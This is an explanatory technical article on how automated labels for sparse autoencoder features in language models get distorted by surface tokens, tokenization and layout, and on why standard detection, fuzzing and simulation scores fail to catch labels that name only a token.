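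For the other feature, the explainer produced a sensible label from the top examples, about food, meals and leftovers, with an accuracy of 0.89. When given the wider sample, it described tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. Accuracy fell to 0.57, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing. The weak activations made the topic harder to identify, so the explainer described the grammar of the surrounding words instead.

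Short excerpts are a plausible cause of token labels, since the explainer can't mention context outside the excerpt. The conditional-language feature that Lin and colleagues measured draws on the equivalent of 34 positions, more than a whole Delphi excerpt. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on such features and leave them for later work. But when they varied the excerpt length, the scores hardly changed. A few words may usually reveal enough about the wider text, or the scores may not be sensitive to the difference.

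The demand for brevity has less support as a general explanation. Bills and colleagues list the focus on short labels as a limitation, since a neuron's behaviour may be too complex for a short description. But "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'" includes the context in seven words, within even the ten-word limit. Brevity should matter more when the context is hard to put into words.

Labelling methods have nevertheless moved towards shorter labels. Neuronpedia's *np_token-act-pair-logits*, a modified version of OpenAI's method, has included a request for more concise labels since May 2025. The explainer must also leave out openings such as "phrases related to". Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* enforces short labels and shows the most strongly activating tokens separately. These two conditions seem the most likely to favour token labels.

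One label on Neuronpedia accidentally includes the explainer's reasoning. The explainer had a list of the strongest tokens, a list of the tokens right after them, and a limit of 3 to 20 words. Its reasoning includes several versions of "famous titles' first words", a word count for each, and a concern that a shorter version would lose the part about the next word. In a model that processes text from left to right, the context that triggered the feature must come before the next word, though the next word may help explain how the feature affects the model's predictions.

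Explainers can produce different labels for the same feature even when they use the same method. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page shows three labels for one feature of Gemma 2B. GPT-4o's label was "names of places or locations", and GPT-4 Turbo's covered both places and proper nouns. GPT-4o mini's label was about economic agreements and negotiations. Whether a label describes the marked words or the topic therefore depends partly on the explainer.

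### Examples from one document or several

A set of examples can also bias the label too far towards the topic. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. One of them, in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, fires on long stretches of text whose subject changes from one document to the next. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label this feature from five examples at a time, either from the same document or different ones.

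With examples from one document, the labels were specific, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series", "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", and one about trauma and its effects on children's mental health. With examples from several documents, the same feature received labels such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" and "Describing a state of being in control, leading, or advancing". None of the 20 published labels names a particular token, perhaps because the marks cover whole stretches of text, so no single word stands out.

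Sun and colleagues suspect that the feature tracks whatever the current text is about. To test this, they pushed the model's activity towards this feature, or towards a partner feature that points in nearly the opposite direction, while the model continued a text. A judge then decided which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judge found 4% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 71% when they came from other texts. The push had apparently brought up ideas from the current text rather than a theme the feature has in every text.

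If they are right, "Greta Van Fleet" describes the feature correctly in one document and wrongly in almost every other. They can't rule out that the feature stands for something general that is hard to put into words. They also note that examples from a single text could make the label of any SAE feature too specific. Without an ordinary feature for comparison, the size of that effect is unknown.

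The same thing could happen to the "don't stop" neuron. If all its examples came from one article about smoking, an explainer might label it "advice on quitting smoking". Taking each example from a different document prevents this, but then the passages share little besides the phrase "don't stop" or "can't stop". "Stop" is the only part of that phrase that is the same every time, and the only part that is marked.

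## How do tokenization and text formatting distort labels?

Pipelines mark tokens, and a token can be a fragment of a word, a space or a digit. When the mark falls on such a token, the explainer can mislabel the feature. It may name a word fragment when the feature depends on the whole word, or the whole word when the feature depends only on the fragment.

### How a tokenizer splits words

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. Many tokenizers build this vocabulary by byte pair encoding (BPE), which starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a sample of text. Common words usually end up as one token, while rarer words stay in several pieces. Because the merges are based on frequency, the cuts often make no sense to a reader.

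*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which one tokenizer split into two tokens:

Libert | arian

Earlier researchers found neurons that respond to this word. Neither piece alone identifies the word, since "arian" could also be the end of "vegetarian".

The model therefore has to put the word back together. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges at its last token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how this happens in Llama 2 7B. They took words that are normally a single token, split them in two, and compared the model's vector at the second piece with its vector for the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "poor" split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error" split into "err" and "or". Both splits end in "or", so the difference must come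 from the first piece.

They then copied the output of an early attention layer at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and the vector at "or" then resembled "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap on average. In a similar comparison with ordinary phrases that share a last word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", it closed only 6%.

When "poor" is split into several tokens, a feature for the word could fire on the last one, "or", which has nothing to do with poverty. This is the "don't stop" problem inside a single word, because the activation is marked on the last token but depends on the one before it. Labeling the feature "the token 'or'" would be surface token bias. Busigin and Pinter's splits are artificial, but Dooms and Wilhelm point out that many common words do take several tokens. Some of the features they counted as responding to pairs of tokens are probably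 just features for words.

The model doesn't always reassemble a word from its tokens. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted nearly the same continuations as for the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". An explainer reading the same passage would see only "advanced".

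The piece the feature fires on also matters. At "Libert", the model has not yet reached "arian". A feature that fires on the first piece of a word can't depend on the rest of the word, although earlier text may make the rest easy to guess.

### Spaces, capitals and split characters

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so "stop" at the start of a text and " stop" inside a sentence are different tokens. Software often prints a special symbol to make the space visible, as *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) notes for its own tokenizer. Punctuation can also merge with letters, as in "(x", one of the strongest tokens for a mathematics feature in that paper.

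Capital letters add further variants. Sun and colleagues describe a feature near the end of Gemma 2 2B that makes the model more or less likely to produce tokens beginning with M. The tokens it affects most include "MM", "mM", " MM" and " mm", each a separate entry in the vocabulary. The model receives tokens as numbers, which don't indicate that these four share the same letters. The same word written in two scripts, such as Serbian's Latin and Cyrillic, may have no tokens in common.

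Counting token-bound features requires deciding which of these variants to treat as the same token. Cho and colleagues ignore capitals and leading spaces when they compare a feature's top tokens, but they use the leading space to decide whether a token is a complete word. This test counts some fragments as complete words, because the first piece of a split word also begins with a space. It also excludes complete words that directly follow a bracket or quotation mark.

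Some tokenizers can split a single character across several tokens. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, "é" takes two bytes, most Chinese characters take three and most emoji take four. If the vocabulary has no token for all of a character's bytes, each token holds only some of them, and software can print only a placeholder. An explainer that receives the placeholder can't identify the character that made the feature fire. It is unknown how often this distorts labels.

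Ronge and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 the nonsense string "njowdcoffeekd". The layer 18 feature that normally responds to the topic of coffee fired on the token "ffe" in the middle. Someone who saw only that token would have little reason to think of coffee.

### When the explainer reads the whole word

The layer 29 feature labelled "references to coffee" is a clearer case of a concept label on a feature tied to a specific token. Ronge and colleagues tested it on a passage about a café, with a barista, espresso beans, cappuccinos and coffee. The feature did not fire on any of the coffee terms, even "coffee", because it fires on the token "coff" and Llama 3.1 treats "coffee" as a single token. In another passage, it fired on both "coffeeshop" and "coffin", which the tokenizer splits. The label therefore wrongly predicts firing on "espresso" and fails to predict it on "coffin".

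Changing the model's activity gave a similar result. Ronge and colleagues had Llama continue a sentence about a funeral at which "five people lowered the", and the next word was normally "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, the model wrote "casket", which keeps the meaning but not the string "coff". The label fit better when they strengthened the feature, which changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. The feature's effect on the output seems to include the word "coffee", even though the feature doesn't fire on that word in the input.

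Another feature is labeled "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts", but it fires on the string "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals". Strengthening the feature made Llama name Morocco instead of Algeria when asked for a country in North Africa, which seems to confirm the label. But when the prompt was "My day starts", strengthening it made Llama write about the morning and a "morning routine", with no mention of Morocco.

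The explainer, OpenAI's o4-mini, could have produced both labels by reading whole words. Suppose the pipeline marks the firing token, so that a passage contains "«coff»eeshop". The explainer would recognise the whole word and might not consider its first four letters separately. If most of the examples contain words like "coffeeshop" and "coffeehouse", the passages also have coffee in common. A few examples with "coffin" or "coffers" would count against this label, but the explainer may not have received any, or may have treated them as noise.

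Another label suggests that mixed examples do help. A feature in layer 1 is labeled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", which makes sense only if the feature responds to spelling. But the explainer listed two topics instead of naming the shared letters, so someone reading the label would not expect the feature to respond to "coffers".

The evidence on "cappuccino" is harder to interpret. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across Llama 3.1 whose labels mention coffee, and tested them on coffee words. Every feature that responded to "cappuccino" fired only on the piece "app". If these features fire on "app" in any word, their labels have the same fault as the label "references to coffee". But "app" follows a "c" in "cappuccino", and a feature could recognise the word from the two pieces together. Testing the features on words such as "application" would distinguish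 these possibilities. The layer 18 coffee feature fired on "ino" in the misspelling "cappuchino", which suggests that at least this feature responds to more than the string "app".

Explainers can name fragments when the evidence is clear enough. *Position* (2025) lists one label for the token "int", "both as a suffix and as a programming token", and another for common strings of two to four letters inside longer tokens. In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 described a feature as responding to "perpetuate" and its inflected forms, and also mentioned the initial fragment "perpet". From that label, the reader learns which word matters and where in the word the feature fires.

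### The marker at the start of every text

Llama 3.1 also uses tokens that correspond to no visible text, including one that marks the beginning of every input. Ronge and colleagues list eight features, from layers 1, 10, 20 and 30, whose largest activation is on this marker, and none of the labels mentions it.

| Layer | Label | Activation on the opening marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | occurrences of the word "this" | 245 |
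| 10 | numerical data related to years and events in history | 123.5 |
| 20 | monetary values and financial information | 156 |
| 30 | topics related to skincare and personal well-being | 131 |

Feature activations on the beginning-of-sequence marker can be orders of magnitude higher than those on ordinary tokens, but they contain no information about the text. No token comes before the marker, so each feature's activation on it is the same for every input. A pipeline that ranked passages by their highest activation would therefore score them all equally, so it makes sense to exclude the marker when choosing examples. This may be why the labels don't mention it.

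The labels can still be accurate for ordinary text. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature for monetary values, a passage about the US Federal Reserve lost its percentages and figures. The main risk is to methods that depend on the maximum activation. If a pipeline expressed each activation as a share of the maximum, 245, an ordinary activation of 2 would be below 1%, and an explainer could easily mistake it for no activation.

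### Features that track position and layout

Some features depend on a token's position in the text, so the token itself can be almost anything. Line length is the best-studied case. Many documents break their lines at a fixed width, and to continue one, a model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. This is difficult because tokens vary in length and the model's input doesn't include their letters.

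*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes ten features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that together represent the number of characters so far in a line. One of these features fires between about 35 and 55 characters into a line, whatever the word. In one prompt, it fires on "called", which ends 42 characters into its line. When the researchers removed the part of the model's activity that represents the count, the effect was large only where the next token was a line break. The model evidently uses the count to determine when to start a new line.

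To label this feature correctly, an explainer would have to see the previous line break in each example and count the characters after it. Finding a loose theme among the marked words is much easier, but neither a topic nor the word "called" would be a correct label.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for features that track position within a line and compared them with their automatic labels. They wrapped 1,000 documents into lines of 150 characters and measured each SAE feature's average activation at every position. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B peaks near character 62, and one in Gemma 2 9B peaks near character 69. The labels often sounded plausible but missed that the features track position. The comparison rests on individual features, so it does not give an error rate.

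Other features track larger units. Sun and colleagues measured how the activity along each feature's direction changes with distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. In Gemma 2 2B, they found features for position within a sentence or paragraph, mainly before layer 10, and features for position within the whole text at all depths. Adding extra line breaks for formatting did not affect the paragraph features. These features apparently track real paragraph boundaries, so "line breaks" would be the wrong label, even though line breaks and paragraph boundaries usually coincide.

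All of these features fire on more than a tenth of tokens, which might help explain some odd labels in Llama 3.1. Ronge and colleagues found a feature in that model that was labelled as being about climate change but fires on 97% of tokens. A feature that fires this often could well be structural, but they did not test what it tracks.

### Can a model recover the layout from the feature alone?

De Schamphelaere and colleagues used a method called activation inversion, in which they trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, an open Chinese model, to write text that makes a given feature fire. The copy receives only the feature's direction and no examples of where the feature fires. During training, it gets a higher reward the more closely the original model's activity on the new text points in that direction.

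The generator wrote eight texts per feature. De Schamphelaere and colleagues ran these through the original model and counted a feature as failed if none of its eight texts made it fire. About 11% of nearly 2,000 features failed. A separate labelling step, done without knowledge of these results, sorted the features by what their activating examples had in common. On a smaller set of 512 features, another language model was given the generator's task, with 16 activating examples instead of the direction.

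| Kind of feature | Full set: failed, given the direction | Smaller set: failed, given the direction | Smaller set: failed, given 16 examples | Features in the full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 37.7% | 33.9% | 11.9% | 167 |
| Copy of earlier text | 34.4% | 15.1% | 10.5% | 32 |
| Number | 27.3% | Too few | Too few | 55 |
| List or table | 25.2% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 103 |
| Named entity | 14.2% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 120 |
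| Word | 4.5% | 7.4% | 2.2% | 818 |
| Topic | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 191 |

The four structural kinds failed 25% to 38% of the time, far more often than features for words or topics. The type of token on which a feature fires most strongly made little difference. Features that peak on punctuation, a digit or a space failed 10.6% of the time, compared with 11.7% for all others. But of 37 features that depend on position relative to spaces or line breaks, 57% failed. A marked comma alone therefore does not show whether a feature responds to commas or to a certain place in a list.

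A failure here means that the generator could not write suitable text, not that the feature had a wrong label, since the generator writes no labels. The failed features fire a median of 2,760 times in a sample of about 61 million tokens, so suitable text exists. The second model failed much less often on lists, tables and templates, so the examples contain much of the structure that the generator could not recover from the direction. An explainer that sees full passages with their layout intact therefore has a better chance of labelling these features correctly than a method that works from the direction alone.

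A model that can reproduce a table may still not write the right label for a feature. It could reproduce the table by imitating its examples, without working out which cell makes the feature fire. An explainer has to identify that cell and describe it.

The generator's failures also resemble misleading labels. Its texts for failed features were coherent, but their subject was only close to the right one. In a related experiment, De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained small additions to the model that each respond to one three-digit code, and gave the generator the directions that detect the codes. None of its 512 texts contained the right code, although 24% contained some number. Someone reading such texts could easily choose the label "numbers", which would miss the specific code the detector responds to.

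Rarity may explain part of the gap between structural and other features. Failures were concentrated among the fifth of features that fire least often, and the percentages for each kind of feature do not correct for this. If features for templates and tables fire less often than features for words, they would fail more often even if structure made no difference.

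## Why do standard scores reward a label that names only the token?

A scorer tests an explainer's label on text where the feature fires and on text where it doesn't. The standard tests choose the second kind of text at random, so it rarely contains the word that a token label names. The tests therefore rarely expose the label's errors, which occur where the word appears but the feature doesn't fire.

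### Four ways to score a label

Simulation is the oldest method and comes from the original OpenAI pipeline. The scorer reads the label and an excerpt, then predicts the activation on every token. If *a* is a token's real activation and *s* the simulated one, the score is their correlation over all tokens of all excerpts:

*r* = Σ(*a* − mean *a*)(*s* − mean *s*) / √(Σ(*a* − mean *a*)² × Σ(*s* − mean *s*)²)

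A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. OpenAI computed the score on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five drawn at random. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI mixed the two because neurons fire so rarely that random text alone seldom provides a representative sample of firings.

Detection is simpler. The scorer sees five passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether the label predicts a firing anywhere in it. EleutherAI first used 50 firing passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random silent ones. Paulo and colleagues later used 100 of each. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

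balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of firing passages accepted + share of silent passages rejected)

Guessing gives 50%, however many passages of each kind there are.

Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage and has the scorer judge whether the marks fit the label. In EleutherAI's first version, the feature fired in every passage. Five out of seven passages had the correct tokens marked, and the other two had marks on randomly chosen tokens where the feature did not fire. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a different mixture, in which half the passages have correct marks, a quarter contain firings but have the marks on other tokens, and a quarter contain no firings and have random marks.

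In generation scoring, a language model reads the label and writes passages that should make the feature fire, ten per label in EleutherAI's tests. The score is the number of passages that do.

| Method | What the language model does | Where the silent examples come from |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for every token | Random excerpts, and the other tokens in the firing excerpts |
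| Detection | Accepts or rejects whole passages | Random silent passages |
| Fuzzing | Accepts or rejects marks on tokens | Random tokens, in firing or silent passages |
| Generation | Writes passages that fit the label | None chosen in advance; they are the written passages on which the feature fails to fire |

### A worked example

In an invented example, a text of one million tokens is cut into 31,250 windows of 32 tokens. "Stop" occurs 1,000 times, each time in a different window. The feature fires on 100 of these occurrences, always after "don't" or "can't" and with equal strength. The label is "the word stop", and the scorer applies it without mistakes.

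As in the smaller example earlier, recall is 1 and precision is 0.1.

In detection, the label correctly accepts all 100 firing windows. There are 31,150 silent windows, and 900 of them contain "stop", so the label wrongly accepts 900 / 31,150 = 2.9% of them. This gives

balanced accuracy = ½ × (100% + 97.1%) ≈ 98.6%

Nine out of ten predicted firings are false, yet the score is nearly perfect. In a test with 100 silent windows, only about three would contain "stop". *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) scores each label on only ten firing and ten silent examples. If the ten silent windows were random, about three tests in four would include no "stop", and the token label would score 100% in those tests.

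The result changes with token-matched negatives, which here are silent windows that contain "stop". The label matches all of them, so its balanced accuracy is ½ × (100% + 0%) = 50%, the same as guessing.

Fuzzing is even more lenient than detection. A judge using the label accepts every correct mark on "stop", and would accept a wrong mark only if it fell on a "stop" where the feature is inactive. Fewer than one token in a thousand is such a "stop", so balanced accuracy is over 99.9%.

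For simulation, let *p* be the share of tokens on which the feature fires and *q* the share on which the label predicts a firing. If all activations are 0 or 1 and recall is perfect, the correlation simplifies to

*r* = √(*p*(1 − *q*) / (*q*(1 − *p*))) ≈ √(*p*/*q*) = √precision

The approximation holds when firings are rare. Over the whole text, the token label scores √0.1 ≈ 0.32, which would be a clear warning. It scores much higher on OpenAI's mixture of five firing excerpts and five random ones. Suppose each firing excerpt contains one "stop", on which the feature fires. The random excerpts, at 64 tokens each, total 320 tokens and contain about 0.3 "stops" on average. The label then makes five correct predictions and about 0.3 false ones, so it scores √(5/5.3) ≈ 0.97.

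The problem therefore comes more from the choice of text than from the formula. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested the measures on simulated neurons that match a concept exactly. When the researchers widened the label to cover extra cases, recall did not change, but precision and correlation fell. Correlation can therefore detect a label that is too broad, provided that the sample includes cases the label wrongly covers.

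*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that simulation scores were significantly lower when computed only on random text than on the usual mixture. This fits the calculation, although labels written from the strongest firings may describe weaker ones badly, which would also lower the scores on random text.

### How the token label can win

The correct label in the example, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'can't'", scores 100% on detection if the scorer applies it perfectly, only 1.4 percentage points more than the token label. But it's harder to apply, because the scorer also has to check the preceding word. If the scorer misses just three of the 100 firings, the correct label falls to 98.5%, below the token label, and anyone choosing between the two by this score would keep the wrong one.

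Real scores are much lower than those in the example. Paulo and colleagues' labels for Gemma 2 9B had a median detection accuracy of 0.74, with the middle half of features between 0.63 and 0.85. Vague wording, weak firings and scorer mistakes apparently lower scores by far more than the 1.4 points lost when a label omits the context, so the scores give little reason to suspect that a label names only the token.

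Token labels also pass when researchers use standard scores as a filter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) analyses the words in labels and keeps only features with a detection accuracy above 0.7, to exclude low-quality labels. A token label such as "the word stop" would easily pass this filter.

The designers of these scores knew about the problem. EleutherAI wrote in 2024 that simulation favours recall, and that detection and fuzzing have a similar problem because random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. Paulo and colleagues add that most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages where a feature doesn't fire can't show whether it fires on a token everywhere or only in one context.

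### Common words are different

Detection does give a token label a low score if the token is common enough. Suppose "the" makes up 5% of a text, and a feature fires on it only in mathematical writing. The probability that a 32-token window contains no "the" is 0.95³² ≈ 0.19. The label "the word the" therefore matches about 81% of the windows where the feature doesn't fire, and its balanced accuracy is only about 60%. Its fuzzing score would still be 97.5%, because a random mark lands on "the" only 5% of the time.

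Paulo and colleagues expect this pattern and suggest comparing the two scores to see whether a label gets the token right but the context wrong. One of their features in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal or descriptive tone. The feature fires on "is needed" in one passage and on "is" before "technically correct syntax" in another. The scorer recognised the verbs when they were marked for fuzzing, but in detection, without marks, it missed both passages and wrongly accepted others, including one with "is better in the long run".

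The comparison works for "is" and "the" because nearly every passage tests the label. For "stop", the two scores are 98.6% and over 99.9%, and the gap is easy to miss. Most words in a vocabulary are rarer than "stop" is in this example.

### Why larger dictionaries make it worse

The "stop" example shows why Gao and colleagues expect this failure to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Suppose a larger dictionary has a feature that fires only on "don't stop" in song lyrics, which accounts for 10 of the 1,000 occurrences. The explainer again writes "the word stop".

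| Measure for "the word stop" | Feature fires on 100 of 1,000 | Feature fires on 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Correlation over all text | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Correlation on five firing and five random excerpts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Detection with random silent windows | 98.6% | 98.4% |
| Fuzzing with random marks | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Detection with silent windows that contain "stop" | 50% | 50% |

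The label's precision is ten times lower for the narrower feature, but the standard scores barely change. A team comparing the two dictionaries by these scores would conclude that its labels were equally good for both.

Gao and colleagues did not measure how much worse real labels become. They considered precision too expensive to measure with GPT-4 as the simulator, because a fair sample needs far more text than ten excerpts. For their own dictionaries, they replaced English labels with simple token patterns, which a program can check with little compute.

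### An early check on GPT-4's labels

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) reported the first large test of precision. It used 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, all with GPT-4 labels that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one in a sentence, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. This method tests for false predictions directly rather than relying on random text to contain them. To find missed firings, the researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the label covered it.

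These tests produced the precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 mentioned earlier. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56 and had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. A strong correlation was unlikely because every label in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, but within that range a higher simulation score did not indicate a better label.

One of the published errors looks like surface token bias. A neuron labeled "the word 'most' and words related to comparison" fired in a sentence about "most people" but not in one about "the most talented artist". The label names the right word, but the neuron apparently distinguishes two of its uses. One pair of sentences can't establish what the neuron responds to, though. Many of the other errors have nothing to do with context. For example, a label about days of the week correctly predicted a firing in a sentence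 with "Wednesday" but not in one with "Thursday".

The error rates are now mainly of historical interest because they apply to single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, and to an explainer that newer models have long surpassed. Current pipelines still have the sampling flaw.

### Tests with harder negatives

Generation is the only one of the four methods that tests a broad label on text written from that label. If a model writes ten sentences from the label "the word stop" and uses the word as it is used in ordinary text, the feature will fire on about one of them. EleutherAI tested 300 labels for GPT-2 SAE features this way, and a significant fraction did not produce text that made the feature fire. The labels may have left out critical context, or the model writing the text may have been too weak. EleutherAI did not separate these causes, but suggested that generation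 could help find context-dependent features with overly broad labels.

Generation scoring also rewards labels that are too narrow. A label that mentions only "don't stop" would get a perfect score because every sentence written from it makes the feature fire, even though the feature also fires on "can't stop".

EleutherAI also made detection harder by replacing the random passages on which the feature did not fire with the strongest examples of similar features, meaning those whose directions in the SAE's dictionary are close. Balanced accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance. The drop exaggerates the problem, because similar features often fire on the same passages. EleutherAI did not remove these overlaps, so the scorer lost points for accepting some passages on which the feature did fire.

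Delisle and Tan (2026) avoided this mistake in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which is mainly about another problem with SAEs but includes a test of labels on eight models. For each feature, they collected up to 50 examples where it fired, 50 random examples where it was silent, and up to 50 harder examples where it was silent but a similar feature fired. Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B each wrote labels for the other to test.

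The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the scorer rates a firing example above a silent one. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for 100 randomly chosen features per model, with ordinary SAEs:

| Model under study | Qwen's labels, random negatives | Qwen's labels, harder negatives | Mistral's labels, random negatives | Mistral's labels, harder negatives |
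|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.714 | 0.672 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.791 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.783 | 0.691 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.833 | 0.675 | 0.777 | 0.675 |
| Average of all eight | 0.792 | 0.677 | 0.757 | 0.679 |

On average, harder negatives removed about 40% of the margin over guessing for Qwen's labels and about 30% for Mistral's. Qwen's labels seem clearly better for Gemma 2 9B than for GPT-2 when the negatives are random, but they are practically equal for the two models when the negatives are harder.

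The labels still did much better than chance, so they usually contain some information that separates a feature from its neighbours. It is unclear how much of the drop comes from surface token bias. A similar feature may fire on a different word in a similar context, in which case the label fails for some other reason. Even a correct label might score lower on these examples, because close cases are harder for the scorer to judge. Measuring token bias specifically would require negative examples that contain the feature's own token.

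Scoring each feature separately also means that two features must get the same detection score if they have the same label and fire on the same test passages, even if they differ elsewhere (McCann, 2026, *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*). McCann examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two models and found that 82% shared their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features. In separate notes, the experts recorded details that the short labels left out, such as that some of these features fire in "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", or mainly on objects of prepositions.

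Some of the overlap is harmless. The 101 features come from 18 layers and two models, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. But the notes show that even experts can put the token's category in the label and the context elsewhere.

McCann proposes a score that compares each feature *f* with its closest neighbours. For each neighbour *g*, the scorer reads *f*'s label and rates pairs of texts, where only *f* fires on the first text and only *g* fires on the second. The score is the share of pairs in which the first text gets the higher rating. If *f* and *g* both fire on "the" but in texts on different subjects, the label "the" should score about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection. McCann has not yet tried it on machine-written labels.

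### High scores from untrained models

High average scores can also come from models that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of these models with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, particularly for the larger models.

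A random network can't have learned what mathematical writing is, but it processes the same token consistently. An SAE can therefore find features for individual words, and these are easy to label. To test how much this consistency matters, Heap and colleagues ran a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, and scores dropped to near chance.

They also measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers. In the random models, features stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens, and those that fired on more tokens tended to have lower scores. The trained models also had features that fired on many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels, a difference that the average score does not show. Heap and colleagues interpret these features as more complex and meaningful.

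Some labels for the untrained models have the opposite error. They describe a concept when the feature is probably token-bound. One feature's top examples all mark the word "trainers", in text about shoes, gaming equipment and medical simulators, but its label begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Another feature fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but its label is about people or entities with authority over something. These are individual examples, and the labels may have scored low.

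Heap and colleagues' result is about averages, and they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A dictionary full of token-bound features can still get a high average score, so a high average doesn't show that explainers can describe context.

### Scores without reading the label

A scorer can solve some test sets without the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of GPT-2. The firing examples are 17 tokens long, and in 91% of them the strongest activation is on the middle token. The wrongly marked examples rarely have a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that read the labels.

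Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the silent examples were instead placed at random, the rule would score 88.0%. It would still be ahead on average but win in only about half the runs.

Simulation has a similar weakness. OpenAI's files list the five excerpts with the strongest activations first. Predicting activity throughout those five and none in the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations from the labels.

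The scorers don't seem to rely on these shortcuts. In the few fuzzing examples where the middle position pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each scorer), they rarely chose that answer. The labels also contain information about the features. On ordinary text cut at random points, one commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels, but only 0.013 after Chen shuffled the labels among the features.

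Chen recommends reporting the scorer's result alongside the best score that a rule can reach without the label. This is a sensible minimum, but a token label would usually pass this check because "the word stop" contains far more information than a shuffled label. Chen's proposed corrections concern where excerpts begin and where the marks fall, and don't add excerpts in which the feature's word appears but the feature doesn't activate.

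### The case for cheap scores

Standard scores do have a practical advantage in cost. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing, and $3,600 to $18,700 by simulation, depending on the simulation method. A dictionary can have millions of features, so a more careful test that costs many times as much may never be run on all of them.

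Detection and fuzzing, which take less compute than simulation, also agree reasonably well with other measures. In EleutherAI's first tests, the average of the two scores had a correlation of 0.61 with simulation. On 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with simulation of 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

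However, agreement with simulation is weak evidence about token labels, because simulation has the same blind spot. The human ratings may have it too. Raters judged how well a label described individual passages, and if the feature fired in all of them, they could not notice false predictions. Later human checks show that even a label people have written carefully can score badly.

The scores are more useful for rejecting bad labels. Paulo and colleagues found that random labels had a median score of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, so a label unrelated to its feature is easy to recognise. A high score for a token label is also correct when the feature is token-bound. If a feature fires on every "forever", the label "the word forever" leads to no false predictions, and harder negatives would not change its score.

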